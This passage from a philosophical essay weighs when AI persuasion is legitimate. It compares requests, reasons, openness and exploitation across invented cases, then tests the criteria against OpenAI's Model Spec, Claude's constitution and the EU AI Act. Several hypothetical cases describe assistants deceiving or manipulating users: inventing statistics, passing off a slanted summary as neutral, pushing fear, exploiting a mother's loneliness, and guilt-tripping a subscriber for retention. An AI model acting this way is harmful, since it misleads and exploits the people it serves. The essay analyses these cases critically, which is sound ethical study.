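| Invented Statistics | Objectionable | Mismatch | Match | Mismatch | Mismatch |
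| Unwelcome Arguments | Objectionable | Match | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Announced Push | Objectionable | Match | Match | Mismatch | Match |
| Letter to a Mother | Objectionable | Match | Match | Partial | Match |
| Clear matches | | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The request criterion rules out the warning in Unasked Warning because nobody asked for it. It permits Invented Statistics because the user asked the assistant to change her mind. A defender can reply that she never asked for false figures, but then the verdict depends on whether the figures are true, which is part of how the assistant persuades. The criterion gets Letter to a Mother right because it counts only the target's request.

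The use-of-reasons criterion permits Unwelcome Arguments because the arguments are sound. In Quit Coach, it rejects the flattery the smoker asked for, though not every use of fear or guilt. It matches people's judgements on Slanted Summary and Invented Statistics only if it applies to the reader's thinking and rules out influence through false beliefs.

Openness of aim matches people's judgements poorly wherever the aim is obvious and something else is wrong, as in Announced Push and Unwelcome Arguments. In Invented Statistics, the assistant hides the fabrication but not its aim of changing the user's mind. Letter to a Mother is a partial match because the son may ask for her vote openly but hide how carefully he and the assistant chose the words to work on her loneliness.

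The exploitation criterion permits both Slanted Summary and Invented Statistics, because ordinary trust in an assistant isn't a flaw in judgement. Rudinow's full definition, which includes deception, would count both as manipulation. The exploitation criterion also permits Unwelcome Arguments, since a sound argument can work without exploiting a weakness. In Quit Coach, it rejects flattery and excessive guilt, even though the smoker asked for this kind of help.

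### Why the totals settle little

A different choice of cases would change the ranking. Suppose the table also included the stranger's remark to the hiker about a wrong turning, the warning to the user about carbon monoxide from her barbecue, and the friend's mention of the last bus. All three are unrequested, rational and welcome, so the reasons criterion would match nine of 11 judgements and the request criterion would still match six. If the three added cases were instead Peter's evening of law school statistics, the remarks about cattle to a cook who has refused to discuss meat, and the bleach warning repeated after the user has switched to soap, the request criterion would match nine and the reasons criterion six, because these influences use good reasons but are objectionable.

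The totals also weight every mismatch equally. Permitting fabricated evidence is a much worse mistake than objecting to a little flattery, but each lowers a criterion's count of clear matches by one.

Some of the judgements may be mistaken. Jung and Mellers describe research by David Tannenbaum and colleagues, who found that people liked the same nudge less when they opposed the policy or the politician behind it. These partisan differences disappeared when the description mentioned neither. A vegetarian and a cattle farmer might disagree about Unwelcome Arguments for similar reasons. We could check this by changing the subject to something neither of them cares about and seeing whether they still disagree.

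Being persuaded may also affect how people judge the persuader. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants rated three persuasive AI agents on qualities such as truthfulness and respect. Those who gave an agent higher ratings were also more likely to have been persuaded by it. People may be more easily persuaded by agents they consider honest, but they may also think better of an agent after agreeing with it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the possibility that an AI system could change users' views about what counts as manipulation. Those users' approval would then be poor evidence that its methods were acceptable.

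Even reliable surveys would not settle the moral question. Sunstein (2015) accepts this in *Do People Like Nudges?*, although evidence about people's views affects what governments are willing to do. Sommers likewise distinguishes what the public thinks about consent from what is morally right. If most people think a deceived patient has consented, philosophers have a reason to re-examine their theories, but the majority could still be wrong.

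A criterion can also identify wrongs without explaining them. A shop alarm may detect every theft, but setting off the alarm isn't what makes theft wrong. The request criterion similarly gives the right answer about the son's letter for a poor reason. Under the request criterion, the letter is wrong because his mother didn't ask for it, yet few people would object to an honest letter that she hadn't asked for.

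Slanted Summary raises the same difficulty in another way, because it is wrong under three criteria and the table can't show which of them explains why. Comparing it with the version headed "The case for rent control" helps more. The user's complaint about that version is much milder, so most of the original wrong seems to come from the false description, not from the lack of a request.

### Revising the judgement on Unwelcome Arguments

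The judgement on Unwelcome Arguments is the best candidate for revision, because three of the four criteria conflict with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a well-supported theory of manipulation might lead us to change our minds about particular tactics. Here the change could be fairly small. We could still think the assistant behaves badly but deny that the fault lies in how it influences the user's beliefs.

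Suppose the user says she doesn't want to hear about football, and the assistant keeps telling her the latest scores. She has a very similar complaint, although the assistant isn't trying to change her mind. In both cases it ignores her wishes about a conversation that is supposed to serve her. If that is the whole objection, a theory of legitimate influence doesn't need to explain it. With this revision, the reasons criterion would have seven clear matches, openness and exploitation would have five each, and the request criterion would fall to five.

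The argument is strong if the question is whether the assistant manipulates her, since her refusal to hear sound arguments doesn't make them unsound. It is weaker if the question is whether the influence is legitimate. Arguments against eating meat may threaten beliefs she has a stake in, whereas the football scores only waste her time. If she minds the arguments more for that reason, part of her complaint does concern influence, and the revision removes too much. Researchers could test this by asking people to compare the two cases, with message length and clarity of refusal held constant.

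## Whether a request matters in its own right

People seem to judge persuasion both by whether someone asked for it and by how it is done, but one of these might matter only because of the other. A request might be useful only because it makes the aim known, or bad methods might be objectionable only because people wouldn't agree to them. If either were true, the question of which matters more would largely disappear.

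### Requests as information

Unlike the user in Slanted Summary, the user in Requested Brief knows she is reading one side of the debate about rent control. If this is the only difference that matters, a request is just one way of letting a reader know that a text is one-sided.

Breakey lists four ways a listener may come to expect a speaker to leave things out. Someone may announce it, as when a court tells jurors that it will keep certain evidence from them. The speaker's job may be to persuade, like a politician's or a salesman's. The argument may be openly hostile. Or the speaker's expertise may make it obvious, since nobody expects a science teacher to volunteer the case for a flat earth. The listener doesn't have to ask for anything in any of these situations. A barrister who gives jurors a one-sided speech doesn't manipulate them, even though they didn't request it.

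The user's complaint about the version headed "The case for rent control" is much milder, which also supports the reduction. She could make the same complaint if the assistant had sent her a lentil soup recipe, which suggests that the complaint has little to do with influence.

Openness is less useful to someone who has no other source of information. Breakey thinks a listener who expects omissions can decide whether to continue and can look for other sources. But suppose a voter's only available help before a housing referendum is a city's assistant, which answers every question with a page headed "The case for rent control". She knows the page is one-sided, but she can do little except read it or go without help.

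Unwelcome Arguments shows that refusals matter even when aims are open, but not that the absence of a request matters. It may look like a clearer counterexample because the user objects even though the aim is obvious, but she has refused the arguments, whereas the user in Slanted Summary never asked for advocacy. A better test would leave out the refusal.

### An uninvited coach

Suppose an assistant is helping a smoker plan his shopping, and he mentions that he would like to quit smoking. The next morning, the assistant announces that it will make him feel guilty until he quits, explains how the guilt is supposed to work, and begins. He knows as much about the aim and the method as the smoker in Quit Coach does, and he also shares the aim. The only important difference is that he didn't ask the assistant to do this.

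Most people would probably say he has a complaint and the smoker in Quit Coach does not. If so, a request can make a difference that information cannot. This comparison is also fairer than the one between Quit Coach and Announced Push, because the users in those two cases wanted different things.

A defender of the reduction might answer that the influencer also learns from a request what the person will accept. The uninvited coach had to guess whether the smoker would accept guilt, and perhaps the guessing was the problem. But suppose the smoker has given the assistant his diary so that it can find the date of a dental appointment, and one entry says, "I wish somebody would just shame me into stopping." The assistant now has strong evidence that he wants this. It should still ask him, just as a surgeon must ask a conscious patient for consent even when sure that the patient would agree.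 The smoker may not want the shaming to come from an assistant, or to start in the week of his mother's funeral, and in any case the decision is his.

Evidence of what someone would want matters more when asking them is impossible or pointless. Breakey says that we should influence people with their consent, or at least in ways we expect they would consent to. Unasked Warning relies on expected consent, since an assistant can hardly ask a user whether she wants to know about a toxic gas without telling her that there is one. Such evidence matters less with a smoker, because the assistant can ask in one sentence whether he would like to feel guilty, without revealing anything.

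The request therefore matters somewhat in its own right, at least when the method of persuasion would otherwise be objectionable. If the uninvited coach had offered only one relevant fact about lung disease, few people would think it needed permission.

### Gibert's reductive view

On the opposite reduction, guilt, flattery and falsehood are objectionable only because their targets don't agree to them. Sophie Gibert's view of manipulation suggests one way to develop this idea. Her article's abstract appears in Soziopolis' listing of the journal issue, *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023). According to Gibert, most philosophers hold some version of the Reasoning View, on which wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences the target's practical reasoning. She replaces this with the Reductive View, which traces the wrong to the target's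 other rights, specifically rights against interference.

People can usually waive their rights. If every objection to bad means of persuasion depends on a right that the target can waive, her agreement would remove every objection she could make.

Gibert doesn't draw this conclusion, and she doubts that waivers explain why some manipulation is permissible. Parmer sets out Gibert's argument using a business negotiation. Gibert thinks it is acceptable to play on the other negotiator's ego, but wrong to bring up sensitive information to make him too ashamed to bargain well. She argues that if negotiators had waived a right against having their reasoning made worse, both tactics would be legitimate. A defender of waivers must therefore explain why the negotiator's waiver covers the first tactic but not the second.

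Parmer replies that people can waive one right and keep another. A woman who invites a neighbour into her house can't complain that he is trespassing, but she can complain if he breaks down the door. Similarly, the negotiator may have waived his right against manipulation and kept his right to privacy. This seems to answer Gibert's argument. It shows that waiving a separate right against manipulation would not make every tactic permissible, though it doesn't prove that such a right exists.

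The uninvited coach is a difficult case for Gibert. Unless his guilt-tripping infringes some other right, it isn't wrong as manipulation, so there is no wrong for the request in Quit Coach to excuse. She could say that people have a right that others not work on their feelings uninvited. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the rights in her theory should be ones we have independent reason to believe in. This right is also very close to a right against manipulation, so adding it would leave little of the reduction.

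Parmer thinks Gibert must also explain why people so often complain of being manipulated if their real complaint is always about something else. This objection is weaker, because people can notice a wrong without identifying which right it violated. For example, a customer who says that a garage ripped him off may have trouble saying whether it lied, overcharged him or did unnecessary work.

Massimo Renzo, who has criticised Gibert's view, argues that manipulation involves a wrong of its own. He writes that a manipulated person's agency is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself". Iago, for example, needs Othello to reason about the handkerchief, feel betrayed and act on that feeling, because Othello's own choices will then carry out Iago's plan. Renzo regards this as a special way of using a person as a means. If he is right, a list of familiar rights, such as privacy and property,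 could leave out part of what is wrong with manipulation.

A simpler problem with explaining bad means by lack of agreement is that people have reasons to refuse such means. A diner refuses spoiled fish because it is spoiled, and her refusal doesn't make it bad. Similarly, made-up figures may give false beliefs to someone who wants to know whether a view is true. That gives her a reason to refuse them, even if she has never considered whether to allow them. Her lack of agreement can add to the wrong, but it doesn't explain why she would refuse.

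Sometimes a user's refusal does make an argument objectionable when nothing in the argument itself would. For example, there may be nothing wrong with an argument against eating meat until a user says she doesn't want to hear it.

### Asking to be deceived

The user in Invented Statistics never agreed to made-up figures, so we can't tell from her case whether deception would still be objectionable if she had. A case in which someone knowingly agreed to bad means would be a harder test.

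People sometimes ask to be deceived. They buy tickets to magic shows, and a magician doesn't wrong them by hiding a card. They can agree to deception in general without knowing when it will happen. A user could do the same by asking an assistant to slip ten false statistics into their conversations about immigration over the next month, see how many she notices, and give her a list at the end. She would then have no obvious complaint about the falsehoods. Without the request, telling her the same falsehoods would be a serious abuse of her trust.

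Her exercise ends with the truth, which makes it easier to accept. Suppose instead that a man who is afraid of flying asks an assistant for whatever accident figures will get him onto a plane to his daughter's wedding. He says he doesn't care whether they are true and never wants to find out. The assistant invents a figure, he believes it well enough to board, and he gets to the wedding. He could hardly accuse the assistant of going beyond his request. But if accurate figures would have calmed him just as well, most people would think the assistant should have used them. This suggests that some objection to the falsehood remains even though he asked for it.

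The deception may also harm other people. He may repeat the invented figure to his sister, who never agreed to be deceived. The danger is greater when the belief concerns public policy. A woman who asked an assistant to change her opinion of immigration by any means, including lies, might then vote based on her new opinion, and her vote would affect people who had no say in her request. According to the encyclopedia, harm can make manipulation worse without being the only thing wrong with it. Similarly, a request may remove the target's complaint about being deceived without removing the harm to others.

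A request may not completely remove even the target's own complaint. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) discusses someone who offers another person an ornament because of self-denying preferences, which are her own and which she endorses on reflection. It argues that taking the ornament would still be wrong, though less wrong than if she had not offered it, and much less wrong than if the other person had threatened her with violence.

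Similarly, a user who has learned since childhood to regard her own opinions as worthless might ask an assistant to choose her political views and make her believe them. The assistant played no part in her coming to think this way, so her request passes the earlier test of whether the influencer corrupted it. If the post is right, her request would make the influence less objectionable than if nobody had asked, but the assistant should still prefer to help her work out what she thinks.

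### Whose end the influence serves

Renzo objects to manipulation even when it is helpful, because "I am still imposing my end on you." Irving, for example, manipulates Tonya to keep her from returning to an abusive partner. He wants her to achieve her own goal, but that is still his end for her.

This argument is persuasive when the target has no say in the arrangement. It is less persuasive in the case of the neighbour who keeps the key to a smoker's cigarette drawer. She also wants him to reach his goal, but he gave her the job and can take it back. If he decides next week to keep smoking, she should return the key. Her goal depends on his continuing choice, so it seems wrong to say that she imposes it on him. An AI coach can give Renzo the same answer as long as it lets the smoker withdraw his request.

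A commercial coach may also serve more than one goal. Suppose the smoker pays a monthly fee, and the deployer has told the assistant to keep subscribers for as long as possible. The assistant finds that making him feel a little guilty every Sunday keeps him coming back, although he has made no progress since April. He asked for guilt to help him quit smoking, and that request doesn't mean he shares the deployer's goal of keeping him as a subscriber.

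The assistant in Invented Statistics also served a goal the user didn't have. She wanted to give up her view only if it was mistaken, but the assistant acted as if she wanted to give it up regardless. If its arguments had been honest, the difference might never have mattered.

A request can also weaken Renzo's objection to making someone do the right thing for the wrong reason. If the smoker asked for flattery because he had trouble acting on good reasons he already knew, the flattery helps him respond to those reasons.

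### Views that combine the two

If neither the request nor the means of persuasion fully explains why the other matters morally, a theory needs a way to combine them. Robert Goodin proposed an early one in his 1980 book *Manipulatory Politics*. He counts an influence as manipulation only if it is both deceptive and contrary to the target's "putative will".

The second question is about the target's putative will, which is not quite the same as what she requested. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, explains that a person's putative will is the decision she would have made without the manipulation. Without the coach, the smoker would have gone on smoking, so the coaching works against his putative will even though he asked for it. For the test to take account of requests, we would have to consider what the target wanted the influencer to do.

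That change wouldn't solve the other problem with Goodin's test, which is that manipulation doesn't have to be deceptive. Noggle's example is the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential election. It showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite it as manipulation, but Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. Announced Push passes Goodin's test because it isn't deceptive.

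A second approach puts the means first. It rules out any influence that deceives the target or exploits a weakness in her judgement, whatever she asked for, and permits any other influence unless she has refused it. This gives the expected answers about Unasked Warning and Unwelcome Arguments, and it rules out Invented Statistics even if the target asked to be persuaded. Its main drawback is that it rules out false flattery and excessive guilt in Quit Coach regardless of what the smoker asked for.

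A more flexible rule lets a request waive some protections but not others. Parmer's reply to Gibert suggests how this might work. A person could have separate protections against false claims, misleading descriptions of what she is reading, pressure on her weaknesses, and persuasion she has refused. The smoker waives his protection against pressure and perhaps some of his protection against false praise, but his request doesn't permit a forged medical report. The user in Invented Statistics keeps her protection against false claims.

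This rule can match all eight likely judgements, but that is weak evidence for it, because anyone who knows the judgements in advance can choose a list of protections to fit them. If the list were chosen that way, Parmer's complaint that Gibert's rights are ad hoc would apply here too. The rule does give plausible answers in two cases outside the eight. The uninvited coach is objectionable under it because the smoker waived nothing, and the month of false statistics is permissible because the user waived her protection against those falsehoods. The rule would need to give plausible answers in many more cases before its fit was strong evidence for it.

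Greenspan holds that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. One of her examples, which she says people might consider benign, is Tom Sawyer getting his friends to whitewash a fence for him by pretending to enjoy the work. They pay him for the chance. Boys who are always playing tricks on one another may have little to complain about, but an employee would have good reason to complain if a manager used the same trick to get unpaid work.

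On this view, requests matter because they help set the terms of the conversation, including the assistant's role. A user who asks for the case for rent control makes the assistant her advocate for the moment, while one who asks for a neutral summary makes it her adviser. An assistant can't change its role just by announcing the change, so the adviser in Announced Push doesn't become a campaigner by saying that it is about to campaign.

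Greenspan's view has difficulty with relationships whose terms are bad or hardly settled. In some families, people routinely use guilt and loneliness to get their way. A son who does this in a letter to his mother may break no family rule, but he could still wrong her. The terms between users and AI assistants are still developing, and companies have much more power than users to set them. If a company could make manipulation acceptable by making it normal, Greenspan's view would give users very little protection.

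Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* avoids a strict boundary. He thinks that manipulation resembles operating a person like a mechanism, and that an influence can do this to a greater or lesser degree. The encyclopedia lists six features that affect the degree:

- whether the influencer intends to operate the target in this way
- whether the influence works by getting into the target's head
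- whether it exploits psychological vulnerabilities
- whether it lacks transparency
- whether it has effects that the target doesn't want
- how far it departs from what people would expect in the situation

A request can affect several of these at once. The smoker in Quit Coach wants the effect, expects the guilt and knows why the assistant is using it, so the coaching is less manipulative than it would be if an uninvited coach used the same guilt. Cohen's account explains why requests matter without implying that they automatically make influence acceptable. The smoker is still vulnerable, which may explain why some unease about the case remains.

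But a highly manipulative act isn't necessarily very wrong. Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation isn't even pro tanto wrong, because no relevant wrong-making feature is present in every case. Some cases involve no deception, for example, and others no exploitation. But each case might still be wrong for a different reason, so Cohen needs at least one case with no wrong-making feature at all. Putting a nervous guest at ease with a little charm is a reasonable candidate.

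Dowding and Oprea also use a test of this kind, the "hypothetical disclosure test", to measure the degree of manipulation. A practice passes Breakey's "sunlight test" if it could still be effective with the target's understanding and consent. Slanted Summary fails, because a user who understood what the assistant was doing would stop treating the page as neutral. The consent condition is important because the fear in Announced Push might work even on someone who understood it, but she never agreed to it.

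The table applies the five views to the eight cases. It treats Goodin's test as a complete test of legitimacy, although he proposed it only as a test of manipulation. The entries for Greenspan assume ordinary terms between a user and an assistant, and those for Cohen are rough estimates.

| Case | Goodin | Means first | Partial waiver | Greenspan | Cohen's degree of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
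| Requested Brief | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Low |
| Slanted Summary | Objectionable if it changes her view | Objectionable | Objectionable | Objectionable | Fairly high |
| Quit Coach | Acceptable, except for false flattery | Acceptable, except for false flattery and excessive guilt | Acceptable | Acceptable | Moderate |
| Unasked Warning | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Low |
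| Invented Statistics | Objectionable | Objectionable | Objectionable | Objectionable | Fairly high |
| Unwelcome Arguments | Acceptable | Objectionable | Objectionable | Objectionable | Low |
| Announced Push | Acceptable | Objectionable | Objectionable | Objectionable | Fairly high |
| Letter to a Mother | Acceptable unless it deceives her | Objectionable | Objectionable | Depends on the family | High |

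Quit Coach is the only case here on which the means-first and partial-waiver rules disagree, but they would also disagree about anyone else who knowingly asks for flattery, pressure or deception. The partial-waiver rule is more respectful of such people because it lets them decide which methods to accept, but it also requires the influencer to work out what they have accepted. A friend who has known the smoker for twenty years may be able to tell whether "be hard on me" covers a remark about his marriage, but an assistant that met him recently probably can't. A wrong guess could hurt him badly, whereas leaving out the remark would do him very little harm. This is a reason to prefer the means-first rule when requests are vague, but it is a much weaker reason when the smoker has named the method himself or the assistant can ask him what he meant.

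## Which criteria the rules for AI systems use

Companies and legislators have had to write rules about influence even though philosophers have not agreed on a theory of it. Three texts bear most directly on the eight cases: OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave; Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude; and the European Union's AI Act. The Model Spec gives the most weight to requests. Anthropic's constitution mainly restricts the means of influence, and the AI Act adds a test of harm that none of the four criteria includes.

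### OpenAI's Model Spec

Every rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority, which determines who can override it. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), neither users nor deployers, whom OpenAI calls developers, can override the rules at the top. Both can override the defaults below these, but only explicitly. Context alone can override the guidelines at the bottom, so a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate doesn't also have to ask it to swear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the current version, dated 29 October 2026, with an earlier one and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same.

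OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places objectivity and truthfulness in the middle group. This comes close to the request criterion. The user's explicit request overrides objectivity in Requested Brief, but nothing overrides it in Slanted Summary. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the 2026 version, users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer this wish from what it thinks they want to hear. Someone who types "Why is rent control a good idea?" should therefore get both sides, even if her earlier conversations suggest that she would enjoy only one.

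Truthfulness is also a default, so a user may ask for ten false statistics to test herself, as in the earlier example. The user in Invented Statistics asked only for an argument, so the default still applied. OpenAI requires explicit instructions to override it, which leads to much the same result as the partial-waiver rule.

The Model Spec resembles the request criterion except in how it treats deployers. Under the request criterion, only a request from the person being persuaded counts. Under the Model Spec, a deployer such as a mattress shop can also turn objectivity off. OpenAI defends requiring an explicit instruction because it keeps any shift "transparent and legible", but it also notes that users may not know what a developer's instructions contain, so the shop's customers may not be able to see the shift.

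OpenAI has accepted stricter limits for its own products than it sets for outside developers. It promises never to use hidden instructions to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity on purpose, and says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also promised to be transparent with ChatGPT's users about the important rules behind its behaviour, but only encouraged outside developers to do the same.

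Two other rules limit what any request can permit. In an earlier announcement, OpenAI told models to avoid steering users with an agenda. This rule depends partly on requests, since an aim that the user chose is hardly the model's own agenda. It also covers agendas that are admitted, like the assistant's in Announced Push. The second rule is a red line against letting people use OpenAI's models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. No request overrides it, but it doesn't define manipulation, so it gives little help with a case as mixed as Quit Coach.

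The October 2025 version had a more specific rule about politics that neither users nor developers could override. A model could write persuasive political material for a broad audience, such as voters over 40. It could not write material that exploited the particular characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate their political views. This is the exploitation criterion, which applies regardless of who asked.

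### Human agency and what someone "really" wants

The 2026 version makes human agency one of its five core values, which Newsroom America defines as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The danger is that a model will use its judgement to overrule the person it is supposed to help.

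Mowshowitz quotes a warning that a model "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment" when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. If she is about to send an angry email, it can mention that she may regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

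This rules out the uninvited coach, who read in a smoker's diary that he wished somebody would shame him into stopping. The coach could use the diary to predict the smoker's decision, but acted as though the smoker had already made it. A new section on context supports the same conclusion. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its rule that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". Unasked Warning is still allowed, because telling a user about a toxic gas helps her choose better and leaves the choice to her.

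The passage gives less guidance on how much a model may say. Peter's evening of law school statistics could also count as helping Claire to reflect. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The complaint seems fair here, because almost everyone agrees about the angry email, while a third reminder about smoking is much harder to judge. OpenAI may revise the balance, since *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has asked the public where they disagree with it.

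### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, starts with how Claude may influence people. Claude should not do so by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing people's rational agency. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. The first rule combines the exploitation and use-of-reasons criteria. The second resolves a problem with simpler versions of the use-of-reasons criterion, because it allows an appeal to fear of lung disease but not the appeal to fear of missing out in Announced Push.

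The constitution then adds a test of openness. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Slanted Summary fails this test because disclosure would mean admitting that the summary isn't neutral. Announced Push passes, which would be a serious defect if this were the only test, but the ban on exploiting weaknesses rules it out. A more general problem is that training shapes what the model is comfortable disclosing. A model that had learned to regard flattery as good manners might disclose it without hesitation. It would be safer to ask whether the target would object on learning of the influence, which is in effect Breakey's sunlight test.

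Anthropic applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions, and doesn't count it as lying when Claude argues a side, writes persuasively or plays a role that the user has set up. Requested Brief is therefore acceptable, but for a different reason from OpenAI's. The user's request makes it clear to both parties that the page doesn't express Claude's own assessment. This is close to the view that a request matters for the information it gives, and a heading might give the same information.

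On contested political questions, Claude by default offers balanced information, prefers neutral terms and generally doesn't volunteer its own opinions, though it should still state clearly what the evidence has settled. Anthropic compares this position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on every side. None of the four criteria explains this rule well. An honest, open and well-argued opinion on abortion, given to a user who asked for it, would satisfy all four, yet Claude may politely decline to give one. The rule follows from Claude's role, and so resembles Greenspan's view that the terms of a relationship determine what counts as wrongful influence.

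Deployers have less power here than under OpenAI's middle level. They can restrict Claude or give it a persona, but they can't direct it to manipulate users against the users' own interests, for instance through false urgency or threats. The gym that wants fewer cancellations may have Claude describe the new swimming pool, but not invent a deadline.

### The AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act contains two relevant prohibitions. They have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaches them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

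The first covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Three further elements must be present:

1. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
2. It leads the person to a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
3. It causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

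The second prohibition covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

The first prohibition is mostly a use-of-reasons rule, with openness as a secondary criterion. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act), manipulative techniques include some that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, so announcing a technique is no defence. The second element resembles Goodin's test of putative will, and neither takes account of the smoker's request in Quit Coach.

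In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on these prohibitions, though the guidelines don't bind the courts. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. They also confirm that a provider need not intend the harm. For example, the prohibition may apply to a company whose well-being chatbot is meant to support healthy habits but exploits users' vulnerabilities so that they take up dangerous habits, such as exercising excessively without rest.

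A user's request does not seem to make a prohibited technique lawful, because Article 5 has no exception for consent and a person seriously harmed by an influence he asked for has still been harmed. The same recital mentions explicit consent, but only as one of the standards that make psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation lawful. This protects a therapist working within medical rules, but it would be a stretch to read it as permission for any app whose user ticked a consent box.

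A request could still matter indirectly. A smoker who chose to be persuaded through guilt, knowing how it works, may be no less able to make an informed decision. If so, the first element is missing, and his request is evidence that the technique was never prohibited rather than an excuse for using a prohibited one. A request would be much weaker evidence if someone asked in general terms to be persuaded and didn't know what technique would be used.

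| Rule | Main criterion | Effect of the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec: objectivity and truthfulness by default | Request | Overrides the default if explicit, as a deployer's instruction can |
| Model Spec: no steering with an agenda | Request and whose aim it is | Makes the aim the user's own |
| Model Spec: no manipulation or undermining of autonomy | Means, left undefined | None |
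| Model Spec, 2025: no political material that exploits an individual or group | Exploitation of weakness | None |
| Claude's constitution: no exploiting weaknesses or bypassing reason | Exploitation and use of reasons | No stated exception |
| Claude's constitution: comfort with disclosure | Openness | Makes disclosure easier |
| Claude's constitution: persuasive writing is not lying | Request, through shared understanding | Decisive |
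| Claude's constitution: political reticence | The assistant's role | Limited |
| AI Act: manipulative and deceptive techniques | Use of reasons and harm | Evidence only |
| AI Act: exploiting vulnerability | Exploitation and harm | No stated exception |

### Quit Coach under the three texts

OpenAI's rules easily accommodate the smoker's request. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to roast him, and the request generally overrides the default against abuse. Asking the model to use guilt seems similar. The rules also permit flattery on request, because an explicit instruction can override even truthfulness.

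The rules also cover the smoker who types "stop" at midnight. In the 2025 version, OpenAI told the model to disregard an instruction if a later one from the same source contradicts it. The midnight message therefore overrides the January request, and apparently also "Ignore me if I tell you to stop." The 2026 version adds that a request made in one context isn't a lasting preference unless the user says so, as Cornelißen explains. A smoker who asked for a hard talking-to on one bad evening therefore shouldn't get another every time he opens the app.

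Anthropic's constitution gives the same result for accurate fear and proportionate guilt, whether or not the smoker asked for them. False praise is harder to judge. Users may ask Claude for blunt or harsh feedback, and the smoker has arguably set up a role for it to play, so telling him that his willpower is extraordinary may not count as a lie. But the rule against exploiting weaknesses makes no exception for people who offer their own. The text can be read to mean that a man who picks the weakness himself isn't exploited, as with the locked drawer, or that the rule protects him anyway. The disclosure test favours the smoker's request, since he already knows what the coach is doing and why.

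The AI Act permits the coach because giving up smoking isn't a significant harm. It would permit the uninvited coach for the same reason, whereas OpenAI's passage about what someone "really" wants would not permit it. The Act would become relevant only if the guilt did real damage, for example by worsening a serious depression. The smoker's request would then do little to protect the company that made the coach.

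### Letter to a Mother under the three texts

The son is the user, so under OpenAI's order of authority his request counts and his mother's wishes have no standing. By that order alone, the assistant would write the letter, but the Model Spec's 2025 rule on political manipulation prevents this because the letter targets one person and uses her loneliness to change her vote. The red line that remains in the 2026 version also supports refusing, though its references to civic participation and "targeted or scaled" exclusion suggest campaigns more than family letters.

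Anthropic's constitution is less definite. Claude should not manipulate people, but the son will sign and send the letter, and norms about Claude's own honesty don't obviously govern what it drafts for others. Claude should also weigh harm to third parties, so it would most likely offer to help with an honest letter instead. The disclosure test would give a firmer answer if it applied to the mother as well as the user, because few assistants could comfortably tell her why the paragraph about her empty house comes just before the one about the election.

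Article 5 probably doesn't cover the letter. The son is exempt because the Act's duties for people who use AI systems don't extend to purely personal, non-professional use. The company behind the assistant isn't exempt, but loneliness isn't on the list of protected vulnerabilities, although the mother's age might be relevant if she is old. It is also hard to describe one changed vote as a significant harm to anyone.

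If the son instead wanted his mother to sell him her house cheaply, OpenAI's rule on political views would no longer apply, leaving only the general red line. The harm would be financial and possibly severe, so the AI Act would be more likely to apply, at least to a company whose system regularly produced such letters. In both versions, the mother could make almost the same complaint, that her son used her loneliness against her without her consent. None of the three texts treats his request as her consent, but none makes her lack of consent the reason for refusing him.

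### Why a request rule is easier to enforce

The practical case for relying on requests is that a model can see them. OpenAI points out that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what she will do with an answer. It can tell whether she asked for one side, but not whether a paragraph will persuade her by its evidence or by its length.

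Slanted Summary is also easier for auditors to check, because they need only the user's message and the reply. To check whether a reply exploits a weakness, they need a measure of how the reply persuades, and the available measures are poor. The count of techniques by Akbulut and colleagues did not reliably indicate how far people's views moved, and neither did the existing tests tried in *The Hidden Puppet Master*.

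A request rule also limits the developer's power. OpenAI argues that training models to decide which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society would mean judging morality on a very broad scale. Under a request rule, a debater who wants a page against rent control and a tenant who wants one in favour both get one, and the company doesn't have to decide who deserves it.

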